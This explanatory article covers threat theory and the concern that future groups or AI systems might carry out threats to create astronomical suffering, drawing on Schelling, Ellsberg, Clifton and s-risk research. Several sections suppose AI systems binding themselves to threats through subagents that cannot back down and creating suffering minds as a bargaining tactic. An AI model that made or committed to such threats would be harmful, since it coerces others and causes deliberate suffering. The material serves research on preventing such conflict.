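# Carried-out threats between future groups as a source of large-scale suffering

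## How threats work and when they are believable

A threat is an attempt to get something from another party by saying that one will harm it otherwise. Often the harm never comes, because the target gives in or the threatener was bluffing. Sometimes the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Some people who study the far future fear that carried-out threats between powerful groups could cause more suffering than there has been in all of history. Others expect such threats to be rare. Much of the disagreement comes from an old puzzle in bargaining theory about why anyone would carry out a threat that has already failed, since doing so has a downside for the threatener and seems to gain it nothing.

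Suppose that some centuries from now, two groups each control the matter and energy of thousands of stars. One cares only about building monuments. The other cares above all that no mind should suffer. The builders demand a tenth of the other group's stars and threaten to create a vast number of suffering minds if refused. They don't want to do this, because it would use up material they would rather build with. The other group has to decide whether to hand over the stars.

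The *disvalue* of an outcome is how bad it is according to a given moral view or agent. Here, one group regards the outcome as the worst thing that could happen, while the other sees it as a waste of stone. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. The builders' declaration creates an s-risk if there is any real chance that they mean it.

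### Threats, offers and warnings

A threat is a declaration that, unless the target complies, the threatener will make the target worse off than it would otherwise have been. The threatener would not want to carry out the threatened act for its own sake, which distinguishes a threat from a warning. If the builders were going to dismantle a star anyway and told their neighbours to keep clear of the debris, that would be a warning.

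American labour law has to distinguish threats from predictions, because an employer may predict what a union will lead to but may not threaten the staff. In the Ninth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Four Winds Industries, Inc* (1976), the employer's leaflets had told workers that a union would inevitably make unacceptable demands, and that the only possible outcome was a strike in which the strikers lost their jobs to permanent replacements. The court called this a "thinly veiled threat". According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the labour board's usual shortcut is to treat a statement about harm that the speaker controls as coercive, and a prediction as generally not coercive. Control is a good sign of a threat but isn't quite enough, since a party can control a harmful act and intend to carry it out for its own reasons, whatever the other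 side does.

Threats and offers are hard to tell apart because they have the same form. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, but a drug company could put the same choice to a dying patient and be offering a cure. The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion set the terms for most later philosophical discussion of this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry describes the method as comparing the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with a *baseline*. The robber's less welcome half is "keep your valuables and I will hurt you". Normally people keep their valuables and nobody hurts them, so this is a threat. A travel agent's less welcome half is "don't pay, and you get no holiday", which is how things stood already, so this is an offer.

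Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but these words can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. His own hard case is a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two differ. The legal philosopher Alan Wertheimer later argued for always using a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than they ought to be.

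A moral baseline is awkward for groups with very different values, since they may not agree at all on what they owe each other. Both can instead ask what would have happened if the threatener had made no demand. That baseline is more useful here because it picks out harm that exists only as a means of pressure. It needs adjusting, though, because the builders might create the suffering first and then offer to stop it in return for something, so that refusing would merely leave things as they were. The encyclopedia entry reports a case from David Zimmerman that shows how to adjust it. An employer offers a destitute islander work at starvation wages, having stopped anyone from building a boat to leave. Zimmerman compares the offer with the islander's situation without that interference. Similarly, the baseline for the builders' proposal should be the situation before they began the harm for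 the sake of bargaining.

On Nozick's analysis, a threat counts as coercion only if the target gives in; if the target refuses, it was at most an attempt. Much of the philosophy of coercion is therefore about how free or responsible people were when they gave in. Carried-out threats fall outside that work almost by definition, so studying them requires economics and strategy.

Strategists divide threats by what they demand. War Room's *How Much for the Pen*, a podcast from the US Army War College, gives the usual definitions. To deter is to threaten an enemy so that it will not do something, and to compel is to threaten it so that it will do something it would rather not. Slantchev (2014), in a set of lecture notes called *National Security Strategy*, points out that someone who wants to deter can announce the threat and wait indefinitely, acting only if the other side does what it was warned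 not to do. Someone who wants to compel needs a deadline. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador to the United Nations told the Soviets he would wait for an answer until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this bad strategy, since the Soviets could have stalled until their missiles were ready. The builders want to compel. Unless they name a date for the transfer of the stars, the other group can go on negotiating forever, but if they do name one, the builders must either act when it arrives or be seen to back down.

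### The threat game

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out the simplest model of a threat. The threatener first decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the target decides whether to give in. If the target refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat. The parties meet only once, and each knows what the other stands to gain and lose.

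Clifton also gives payoffs for a variant of this game, discussed below, and we can use them for both games. With no threat, each side gets 0. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Suppose that if the target refuses and the threatener doesn't carry out the threat, each side gets 0.

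We can solve such a game by working backward from the last move. At that move, the threatener loses 2 if it carries out the threat and nothing if it drops the threat, so it drops the threat. The target can foresee this, so it refuses and loses nothing rather than giving in and losing 5. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so it has nothing to gain from making the threat.

Another pair of plans looks stable at first. The threatener plans to carry out the threat if refused, and the target, expecting this, gives in. Neither can do better by changing only its own plan. The target would lose 10 instead of 5 by refusing, and the threatener loses nothing by planning to carry out the threat because it never has to do so. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a *Nash equilibrium*. But this one includes a move the threatener would not make if the target actually refused. *Subgame perfection*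 is a stricter requirement. The plans must also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that begins at some later point, including parts that play never reaches. After a refusal, the only choice left is the threatener's, between carrying out the threat for −2 and not doing so for 0, so the plan to carry it out fails this requirement. As Clifton concludes, rational parties who meet once therefore do not carry out threats, because the threats are not *credible*, meaning that the target has no good reason to believe the threatener would carry them out.

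The size of the harm does not affect this argument. If the target's loss rises from 10 to 10 million, the threatener still prefers 0 to −2. It also doesn't matter who would suffer more, because at the last move the threatener compares only its own two payoffs. In his notes, Slantchev sets out to disprove the common idea that a credible threat has to hurt the opponent more than the threatener. The argument does assume that the parties meet only once and know each other's payoffs, so it doesn't cover threateners who have a reputation to protect or motives the target cannot see.

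Slantchev also contrasts threats with promises. Someone who makes a promise owes the reward if it works, whereas a threat is a burden to its maker only if it fails. The builders would therefore be creating suffering minds only after their threat had failed. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling similarly contrasts brute force, which succeeds by being used, with the power to hurt, which works best "held in reserve".

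### Ways of binding oneself

The threatener can make its threat believable if it can change its own last move. A *commitment* is a step that removes or penalizes one's own option of acting differently later. Suppose the threatener in the game arranges to forfeit 3 if it backs down. It would then lose 3 by backing down but only 2 by carrying out the threat, so it would carry it out. A target that knows about the forfeit does better to give in, and the threatener then gets its 5 and loses nothing. The forfeit only has to be larger than the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat, however large the harm to the target may be.

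In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling argues that a bargainer can, paradoxically, gain by giving up freedom of choice. In one example, a seller knows that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to them, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house.

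Schelling also saw the weakness in this arrangement. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Such a contract moves the negotiation to the third party, so it holds only if the third party is hard to reach or hard to persuade.

The essay describes other ways to make a commitment. A buyer can send an agent who is authorized to pay no more than $16,000 by a board of directors that cannot meet again for months. The agent can also have interests of its own. An insurance company threatens to sue more convincingly than a private motorist does because it has future accidents to consider. Union officials who know that management will offer $1.60 can encourage their members to expect $2, until the officials would lose their jobs if they accepted less. Diplomats do something similar with public opinion at home. All of these methods depend on the other side seeing and understanding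 the commitment, because a secret commitment reduces flexibility without influencing the other side.

*The Art of Commitment*, Schelling's later chapter on nuclear deterrence, turns from bargains to military threats. The old method is for an army to burn the bridge behind it, so that an advancing enemy can no longer count on it to retreat. The Greek general Xenophon placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine for the same reason. The general idea is to leave the other side the last chance to avoid a collision. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because somebody saw an option that the deterring government had neglected to close off for itself.

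In a 1959 lecture published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), Daniel Ellsberg observes that threats are inherently hard to believe because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off. He lists four remedies. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably or pledge something it would lose by backing down, which are Schelling's methods. It can also make the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or it can appear irrational or actually be so. Schelling granted that a reputation for impulsiveness can help, but doubted that a government that has to look responsible could keep one up for long.

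A party that cannot back down also cannot correct a mistake, a risk that the small example leaves out. Slantchev discusses systems that retaliate automatically, and notes that any warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a falling satellite. Schelling lists another drawback, the danger that a party will fix its position beyond what the other side is able to concede. Real commitments are often weaker than this, though. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, turns Schelling's theory into a formal model in which a party can retreat from its demand but incurs a penalty for doing so. When the two demands are incompatible, the outcome is a delay and then a concession that carries this penalty, so a clash between commitments of that sort need not end in disaster.

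How far this applies to the builders depends on what future groups will be able to commit to. People today are rather bad at committing to threats, and the law does not help them. Clifton notes that a threatener typically cannot publicly ask to be locked up for failing to carry out a threat. AI systems may be better at it, because they might be able to rewrite their own goals or build successors that cannot back down, and let others inspect their workings to confirm it. Clifton treats this as an open question and also raises the possibility that AI systems will find it harder to be believed, because they lack the signals, such as visible anger, that humans evolved to show they mean it.

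### How much risk each side will accept

Ellsberg treated belief in a threat as a matter of degree. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion* explains this with a real robbery from Ellsberg's lectures, in which a New York bank teller read a note threatening injury and handed over $3,420. Suppose the teller's loss is 0 for refusing and getting away with it, 20 for complying, and 100 for refusing and being hurt. If the chance that the robber carries out the threat is *e*, the average loss from refusing is 100*e*, which equals the loss from complying when *e* is 1/5. The teller should hand over the money if the chance is higher than that and refuse if it is lower. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*.

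With Clifton's payoffs, the target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses and the threatener acts. If the threatener acts with probability *e*, a target that refuses loses 10*e* on average, so it should refuse when *e* is below 1/2. In general, the threshold is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from the executed threat. Military writers reason in the same way. *When Is Deterrence Necessary* (Schaub 2009) describes an adversary who compares the expected value of complying with that of defying, and who discounts the threatened punishment by how likely it seems. It also quotes American doctrine on cases where a party defies a threat it fully believes because complying would be worse. In Clifton's game, this happens when the target would lose more than 10 by giving in.

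The formula also implies that a larger harm lowers the probability at which a target should give in, although it doesn't make a costly threat any more rational to carry out. If the builders could inflict a loss of 1,000, instead of the 10 in Clifton's example, and still asked for only 5, the other group would do better to comply if it thought the chance of them following through was above 1 in 200, so even a threat that is almost certainly a bluff may be enough.

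The threatener can do the same calculation for itself. Suppose it has bound itself to carry out the harm if the target refuses, and the target complies with probability *p*. The threat then brings 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 7*p* − 2. This is better than the 0 it gets from staying quiet if *p* is greater than 2/7, so the threatener will accept a risk of refusal of up to 5/7, about 71 percent. If it threatened many separate targets and 40 percent gave in, it would gain an average of 0.8 per threat while carrying out 60 percent of its threats.

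It is doubtful that as many as six targets in ten would refuse, though, because each one that does loses 10 when it could have lost 5. We can see what fully informed parties would do from the variant whose payoffs Clifton wrote down as a first step towards a proposal for redirecting threats at something harmless. The threatener chooses whether to commit to a threat, and at the same time the target chooses a policy of giving in or refusing. The target's payoff is listed first.

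| | Threatener commits to a threat | Threatener makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target's policy is to give in | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Target's policy is to refuse | −10, −2 | 0, 0 |

Let *t* be the probability that the threatener commits to the threat. The target loses 5*t* on average if its policy is to give in and 10*t* if its policy is to refuse, so giving in is better whenever *t* is above zero. In any equilibrium where a threat is possible, the target therefore gives in for certain, and the threatener, sure of gaining 5, makes the threat for certain. In the remaining equilibria, *t* is zero, so the target loses nothing under either policy, and the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse with a probability of at least 5/7. The harm occurs only in the lower left cell, which has probability zero in every equilibrium.

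It is also the cell that both sides most want to avoid. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an online essay, notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since both parties do better by settling than in the worst case. Here, settling would leave the target better off by 5 and the threatener by 7. The essay adds that the two are otherwise different, because paying an extortionist can invite others to try. If so, the target loses more by giving in than the 5 in the table, and might lose more than 10.

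Clifton does describe one way the parties could end up in that cell without any change to the payoffs. The threatener may act as if the first kind of equilibrium held while the target acts as if the second did, much as each driver in a game of Chicken may count on the other to swerve. In an equilibrium, each side's choice is the best reply to the other's, so this mismatch is a failure to reach one. It doesn't explain why capable parties with so much to lose would fail. Something outside the table has to explain why a target would refuse a threat that will be carried out, or why a threatener would commit to a threat against a target that will refuse.

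## The case that carried-out threats are a leading source of future suffering

A small group of researchers thinks that powerful parties will sometimes carry out threats, even though this is the outcome both sides most want to avoid, and that the resulting suffering could make up a large part of all future suffering. Most of these researchers have worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, or at the Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organization that studies future suffering from all causes.

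### How the concern developed

The concern dates from about 2016. That year, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor pointed out that discussions of humanity's long-term future usually focus on extinction or utopia, but civilization could also survive, spread through space and produce an enormous amount of suffering. According to the Center's *Research* page, Caspar Oesterheld worked out a defence against threats the same year, in unpublished work. An agent would adopt a *surrogate goal*, an added goal that is harmless if violated, so that threats would target it instead of anything the agent really cares about. Tobias Baumann named the idea in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), he called agents who threaten others "an important form of agential s-risks", meaning s-risks that somebody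 brings about on purpose.

After that the work moved towards AI and bargaining. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described commitment races, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the others do, and Clifton's agenda followed in 2020. In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk described its main worry as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems. By 2026 it had two main agendas. One covers the personas that language models take on, including malicious ones. The other covers *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave each at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Surrogate goals are one example. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) presented such changes as an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems.

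### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

These researchers think the future could also go badly in ways other than threats. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts the possibilities by how the suffering would come about.

*Incidental* s-risks arise as by-products when the efficient way to reach a goal involves a lot of suffering, and whoever pursues the goal either doesn't care or won't give up efficiency to avoid it. Factory farming works like this today, though Baumann doesn't count it as an s-risk because the scale would have to be several orders of magnitude larger. A future civilization might do something similar by running huge numbers of simulated minds for research or entertainment, if such minds can suffer.

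*Natural* s-risks arise without any powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same could be happening on many other planets. Baumann worries less about these risks than about the other kinds, since nobody has seen any sign of life elsewhere and there is little reason to expect a vast new natural source of suffering. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, is a bit less reassured, because the Milky Way may have billions of planets that could support life, and the apparent absence of intelligent aliens doesn't show that those planets have no animals.

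*Agential* s-risks are deliberate. Baumann's examples are sadism, hatred of other groups, revenge, and threats that parties make as a conflict escalates. Threats differ from the others because the threatener need not want anyone to suffer. As DiGiovanni notes, AI systems in conflict might create suffering as a tactic even if none of them valued it. In this respect, threats resemble suffering caused as a by-product. But while a farmer loses nothing by switching to an equally cheap, painless way to raise animals, a threatener who switches to something painless no longer has a threat unless the target minds the substitute just as much, which is what a surrogate goal is meant to achieve.

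If the groups in power cared even moderately about suffering, they would avoid a lot of by-product suffering, since they would be willing to give up something to prevent it. But the same concern would also give threateners a target. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions this as a drawback of spreading one's values, because extortionists then become more likely to target those values rather than someone else's.

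### The argument

The researchers make their case in pieces, over many essays. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Technology will greatly increase the harm that a group can do.
2. A group that makes a threat will choose a harm that its target especially wants to avoid.
3. Some groups with resources worth extorting will care a great deal about suffering, so others will have reason to threaten them with it.
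4. Future agents, and AI systems in particular, will find it easier than people do to bind themselves to their threats.
5. Some of these threats will fail, and the threateners will carry them out.

The claim about technology is the least controversial. DiGiovanni compares the future with the Industrial Revolution, which made people richer and also made factory farming possible. Farmers worldwide killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. Settling space would allow much larger populations, especially of digital minds. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. A threat to create suffering digital minds could work on any target that believes such minds can suffer, but carrying it out would cause suffering only if that belief is true.

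The second and third claims make up the targeting argument, which sets threats apart from other dangers. Most goals an agent might have have nothing to do with suffering. DiGiovanni makes this point about AI systems whose training goes wrong, most of which would have no particular interest in making anyone suffer. The monument builders acquire such an interest only because their neighbours care about suffering, and a threat has to involve something the target cares about. So a future with no sadists could still contain a great deal of deliberately caused suffering.

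The targeting argument also suggests that the harm could be unusually severe. A threatener wants whatever will most alarm the target with the resources available, while nobody tries to make by-product suffering worse than the work requires. The same resources could therefore produce much more suffering through a carried-out threat than as a by-product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by-products have a one-in-ten chance of causing 100 units of suffering, or 10 units on average, and that a carried-out threat would cause 10,000. Threats are then the larger source if the chance of someone carrying one out is above 1 in 1,000. If a carried-out threat would cause only 1,000 units, the chance has to be above 1 in 100.

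Suffering that arises as a by-product may also be easy to avoid. DiGiovanni observes that if future engineers can readily design digital workers that don't suffer, incidental suffering on a vast scale becomes unlikely by default. Deliberately caused suffering would then make up a larger share of what remained.

But targets might refuse the worst threats least often, which would make those threats less likely to be carried out. *Research priorities for preventing threats*, an undated essay on Baumann's website, treats the size of the threat a threatener would choose as an open question.

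The target also has to own something worth taking, so a few compassionate people with no resources are not worth threatening. The researchers expect wealthier targets, partly because concern about suffering is widespread. Moral views differ on what makes a future good, but DiGiovanni notes that severe suffering is bad according to most of them. A threat to cause suffering would therefore frighten many possible targets, but it would also make enemies of everyone else who objects to suffering. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, such overlap in values could make extortion harder if the others are able to retaliate. The threatener might even share the value and hurt itself by carrying out the threat. Plenty of threats would also have nothing to do with suffering; someone who wanted to extort the builders, for example, would threaten their monuments.

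DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda gives a more concrete version of Clifton's idea of successors that cannot back down, in which an AI deploys subagents bound to instructions that other parties can audit. This ability would also be useful for cooperation, since an AI could commit to cooperating with anyone who had made the same commitment. But DiGiovanni worries that it could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

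The argument depends most on the claim that some threats will fail. If the other four claims were true but this one were false, there would be a lot of successful extortion, which would be unjust but would not cause suffering through carried-out threats. Easier commitment might even reduce the harm, because more targets would give in. The same essay on research priorities raises the question of whether agents who could predict each other perfectly would ever have reason to carry out a threat. In Clifton's game they would not, since the harm never occurs in equilibrium.

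DiGiovanni accepts that AI systems would have an incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves all of them worse off, but replies that human governments have the same incentive and still fight wars. Political scientists have studied why rational parties do this, and DiGiovanni expects their explanations to apply to very capable AI systems as well. That is a reason to think some threats would be carried out, but it doesn't show whether the rate would be one in ten or one in a billion. The case for threats as a leading source of suffering depends on that rate.

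### How confident its supporters are

The best-known statement of the view is in the preface to Clifton's 2020 agenda, which says that strategic threats against altruistic values, by powerful AI agents or by humans with AI assistance, "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering". Expected suffering is the amount of suffering multiplied by its probability, so the statement can be true even if nobody is likely to carry out such a threat, as long as the result would be bad enough. The words "may" and "among" also hedge the claim. The preface mentions the Cold War as a time when strategic threats put civilization in danger. It is a good precedent for that danger but a poor one for the harm from carried-out threats, because the two sides never carried out their main threats.

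In 2017 Sotala and Gloor argued that s-risks in general are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni's 2023 guide makes a more modest claim, describing the worst s-risks as much less likely than extinction. The two claims don't strictly conflict, since Sotala and Gloor's is about s-risks of every kind.

Baumann has also been cautious. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann calls threats "one of the most plausible mechanisms" for s-risks, but asks whether serious threats might be too unlikely to matter much. Baumann's typology describes its scenarios as informed guesses that together may be a small part of the danger compared with s-risks nobody has thought of yet. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* lists conflict as one of several ways AI could increase suffering, alongside misuse, harmful institutions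 and the concentration of power. None of these researchers gives a probability that someone will carry out a threat on an astronomical scale.

### Whether s-risks are too unlikely to matter

80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, guesses in its profile *S-risks* that s-risks are very unlikely, and much less likely than human extinction. This is part of why it focuses more on extinction. There may be strong incentives to prevent anything so bad, and agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. DiGiovanni adds that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most intelligent agents will want to use the future for something other than suffering.

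The guess from 80,000 Hours covers only outcomes so bad that they would be worse than extinction. 80,000 Hours also thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than has existed on Earth so far, because there could be so many more individuals. Suppose two groups settle the galaxy, most of their citizens live well, and one group carries out a terrible threat against the other. Many people would still prefer this future to extinction, depending on how they weigh the bad against the good, so the guess would not cover it. It would still be an s-risk on the definition used here. Both sides' estimates could also be right, because something very unlikely can still be one of the largest sources of expected suffering.

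The reasons for optimism also apply less to threats than to other dangers. Few agents want suffering, but threats work even when nobody wants it, and they work better the more the target wants to avoid it. Incentives are a stronger reason for optimism, since both parties would rather settle.

There is no independent estimate. 80,000 Hours thinks fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on reducing s-risks, and says this neglect makes their likelihood hard to know. Many of those people started by asking what the worst possible outcome would be, then looked for ways it could come about. That is a reasonable way to look for dangers but a poor way to measure them, since anyone who searches long enough for a route to disaster will find one. Baumann warns of a related mistake, availability bias, in which a scenario seems more representative than it is because someone has described it in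 detail. Threats are easy to describe in detail, and bargaining theory already provides models of them.

### Whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead

Another objection is that nobody can know what would reduce these risks, a problem philosophers call *cluelessness*. An action today has countless effects over millions of years, and we may have no good reason to think that the good ones outweigh the bad ones or the reverse. Publishing an idea for preventing threats might prevent one, or it might cause a different one in a way nobody could have foreseen.

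DiGiovanni's guide offers two replies. The first is that the world may soon enter a *persistent state*, a condition that lasts for a very long time once it begins. If some persistent states are more prone to s-risks than others, we only need to predict which one our actions make more likely, and which one the world enters may be decided fairly soon. AI could bring one about, because the goals of the first AI to outcompete its rivals might last indefinitely. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it will usually try to keep them. The second reply is to leave the problem to people who will know more, and for now to put them in a better position, for example by promoting norms against taking risks with immense suffering.

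Neither reply fully answers the objection. DiGiovanni concedes that it may be very hard to tell which persistent states are dangerous. With threats, even the direction of basic effects is unclear. *Factors of extortion scenarios* could not settle whether the threatener or the target benefits when both become better at predicting each other. Without an answer, we don't know whether making AI systems more transparent to one another would increase or decrease extortion.

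Clifton and DiGiovanni, two of the main researchers on threats, have since taken the problem further with Sylvester Kollin and Nicolas Macé. Their paper *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) proposes ways to decide when we can't assess some of the consequences. Suppose a donation will certainly help ten patients and will also affect trillions of future beings in ways we can't assess. On the usual view, our uncertainty about the trillions outweighs the benefit to the ten, and we have no idea whether to donate. On one version of *bracketing*, we set aside everyone for whom we are clueless about what would be best and decide on the basis of those who remain, so we help the patients. The main objection is that bracketing can rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. *Bracketing Cluelessness* argues that someone who uses a suitable version of it over time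 can still avoid going around the circle and ending up worse off.

They conclude that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the distant future. This is awkward for anyone who prioritises preventing s-risks, but it does not show that threats are a small source of future suffering, because it is about what to do and not about where suffering will come from.

But cluelessness can undermine claims about likelihood too. It can be modeled with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges of values where there is no good reason to pick one. Suppose we can say only that the chance of a carried-out threat, in the example with invented numbers, lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. Then the expected suffering from threats is anywhere from ten times that from by-products to a thousandth of it. The claim that threats may be among the largest sources would be true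 but not very informative.

Supporters can answer that a problem doesn't need a precise probability to deserve some attention. DiGiovanni argues that because few people work on s-risks, the best opportunities to reduce them are less likely to have been taken. This is a fair argument for more research but a weaker one for acting on the research so far, because working on a neglected problem can also make it worse.

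### Whether studying threats makes them likelier

Research on threats could do harm fairly directly, because an analysis of when extortion succeeds is as useful to an extortionist as to a target. AI systems also learn from published text. DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda suggests that AI companies could include good material about safe Pareto improvements in their training data. If models can pick up ideas about bargaining this way, as the suggestion assumes, they could also pick up ideas about making threats.

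Defensive work can be hard to tell apart from preparations to attack. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a defence of holding strong counterthreats against anyone who might try extortion, but from outside this may look the same as preparing threats. Similarly, a commitment method that lets an AI prove it will keep a promise may also let it prove it will carry out a threat.

The researchers have responded partly by being selective. DiGiovanni wants to speed up the kinds of commitment that help cooperation relative to those that don't. The researchers prefer safe Pareto improvements for a similar reason. In the main examples, each party makes the same demands as before, so the change shouldn't provoke conflict by raising demands or make anyone easier to exploit by lowering them. The planned tests check AI models for narrow, unmistakable errors in reasoning about such arrangements. DiGiovanni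 avoids trying to reshape how models bargain in general, partly because that could have large, harmful side effects.

They have also been cautious about timing and publication. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* announced work on "strategic readiness", which means finding out when and how an intervention would reliably reduce s-risks. In its review of that year, the center reported that much of this research was not public. For 2026, it planned to analyse how its own projects might backfire and to work out which developments would show that it was time to act.

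How much harm publication could do depends on what the researchers publish. Kidnappers have long pressured people by threatening what they care about, and Schelling and Ellsberg worked out much of the theory in the 1950s, so a capable threatener would learn little from another abstract model. Practical methods for making an AI's commitments impossible to revoke could help a threatener more, and there is a good case for holding those back. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the reasoning, in a field with only a few dozen researchers and no agreed estimate of how likely the danger is.

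## The case that threats could cancel the gains from trade between value systems

Threats also worry some people who began by asking how good the future could be. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, starts from the view that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will ever agree on which futures those are, or want to aim for them if they do. They put more hope in a minority who hold the right values, whatever those turn out to be, and who get most of what they want by trading with everyone else. But the ability to make binding bargains also lets groups make binding threats, and a fairly small amount of carried-out harm could undo what the trading achieved.

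### What moral trade could achieve

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and that she will give 1 percent of her income to help the poor. Each thinks the other's change is well worth their own small sacrifice. Opponents can trade too. If one person is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and another is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, both may prefer that the whole $2,000 go to Oxfam.

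Future groups could do the same on a much larger scale. In Forethought's example, most people want a very good society of a familiar kind, and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way while the minority settled all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade today, since Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats. Forethought expects that very advanced AI could make contracts unbreakable and easily search for deals that people would never have noticed.

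MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. Arguments like these have since raised his estimate to 5 to 10 percent. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, adds the "big caveat" that the case for a figure comfortably above 1 percent leaves s-risks aside. The summary lists threats as one of three challenges to the hope for compromise and warns that, if nobody prevents them, the future could "end up worse than nothing".

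### How a threat differs from a trade

Ord calls the outcome without a trade the *default*. In a free trade, each party will turn down anything it considers worse than the default, so Victoria can always refuse and stay where she was.

A binding threat makes the threatened harm the default outcome if the two sides don't reach a deal. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Bob either loses the resources or lets the animals suffer, and in both cases he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. As in Clifton's game, both sides would rather settle than see the threat carried out, so giving in looks like a trade, although it leaves the target worse off than before the threat.

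Ord discusses a case that lies between the two. Someone who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay them to stop. Ord accepts that such incentives could use up a significant part of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts that they could make it harmful overall, because people who strongly believed that their offers were making things worse would stop making them. This argument is strongest when the payer has to make the first move. But Alice doesn't wait for an offer, and once she has committed herself, Bob can't avoid a loss by not making one. Even in Ord's case, each payment might be worthwhile to the person making it, while the payments together encouraged more people to start eating meat.

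Unbreakable contracts don't solve this problem. A contract can ensure that Paul stops eating meat but, as Ord points out, it can't show that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Similarly, it could let Alice prove that she will carry out her threat, but it wouldn't show whether she would have thought of mistreating animals if Bob hadn't cared about them.

Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something he wants. Forethought finds these threats less concerning because a threatener can generally get more leverage from causing harm than from removing a matching amount of good, if both require the same sacrifice. Many threats to withhold something would also count as offers on the baseline used here, since Alice would not have provided it if Bob had never come along.

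### Which moral views are most exposed

How much a carried-out threat matters depends on how a moral view adds up value. Views that are *unbounded above* place no limit on how good things can get. The main examples are *linear* views, on which twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Views that are *bounded above* have a ceiling, which a flourishing civilization in a single galaxy might come close to reaching. A view can also have a floor, which limits how bad things can get.

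Some views with a ceiling on value apply it to the net total, while others apply it to the good alone and subtract the harm afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that the ceiling is 100 and a civilization produces 1,000 units of good and 200 units of harm. If the ceiling applies to the net total of 800, the future is worth 100. If it applies to the good alone, the good is worth 100 and the harm subtracts 200, so the future is worth −100. Producing more good wouldn't help in that case, because the good is already at its ceiling. If the harm also had a floor of −100, the future would be worth zero.

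Forethought goes through the main combinations on the assumption that carried-out threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| Moral view | If groups carry out some threats | If someone prevents the threats |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, counted together, bads don't weigh heavily | Mostly great future likely | Trade can bring a mostly great future |
| Ceiling, counted together, bads weigh heavily | Mostly great future unlikely | Trade can bring a mostly great future |
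| Ceiling, counted separately, floor at least as far from zero | Zero at best | Trade can bring a mostly great future |
| Ceiling, counted separately, no floor or a much deeper one | Probably worse than nothing | Trade can bring a mostly great future |
| No ceiling, bads don't weigh heavily | Uncertain | Trade probably falls short |
| No ceiling, bads weigh heavily | Mostly great future unlikely | Trade probably falls short |

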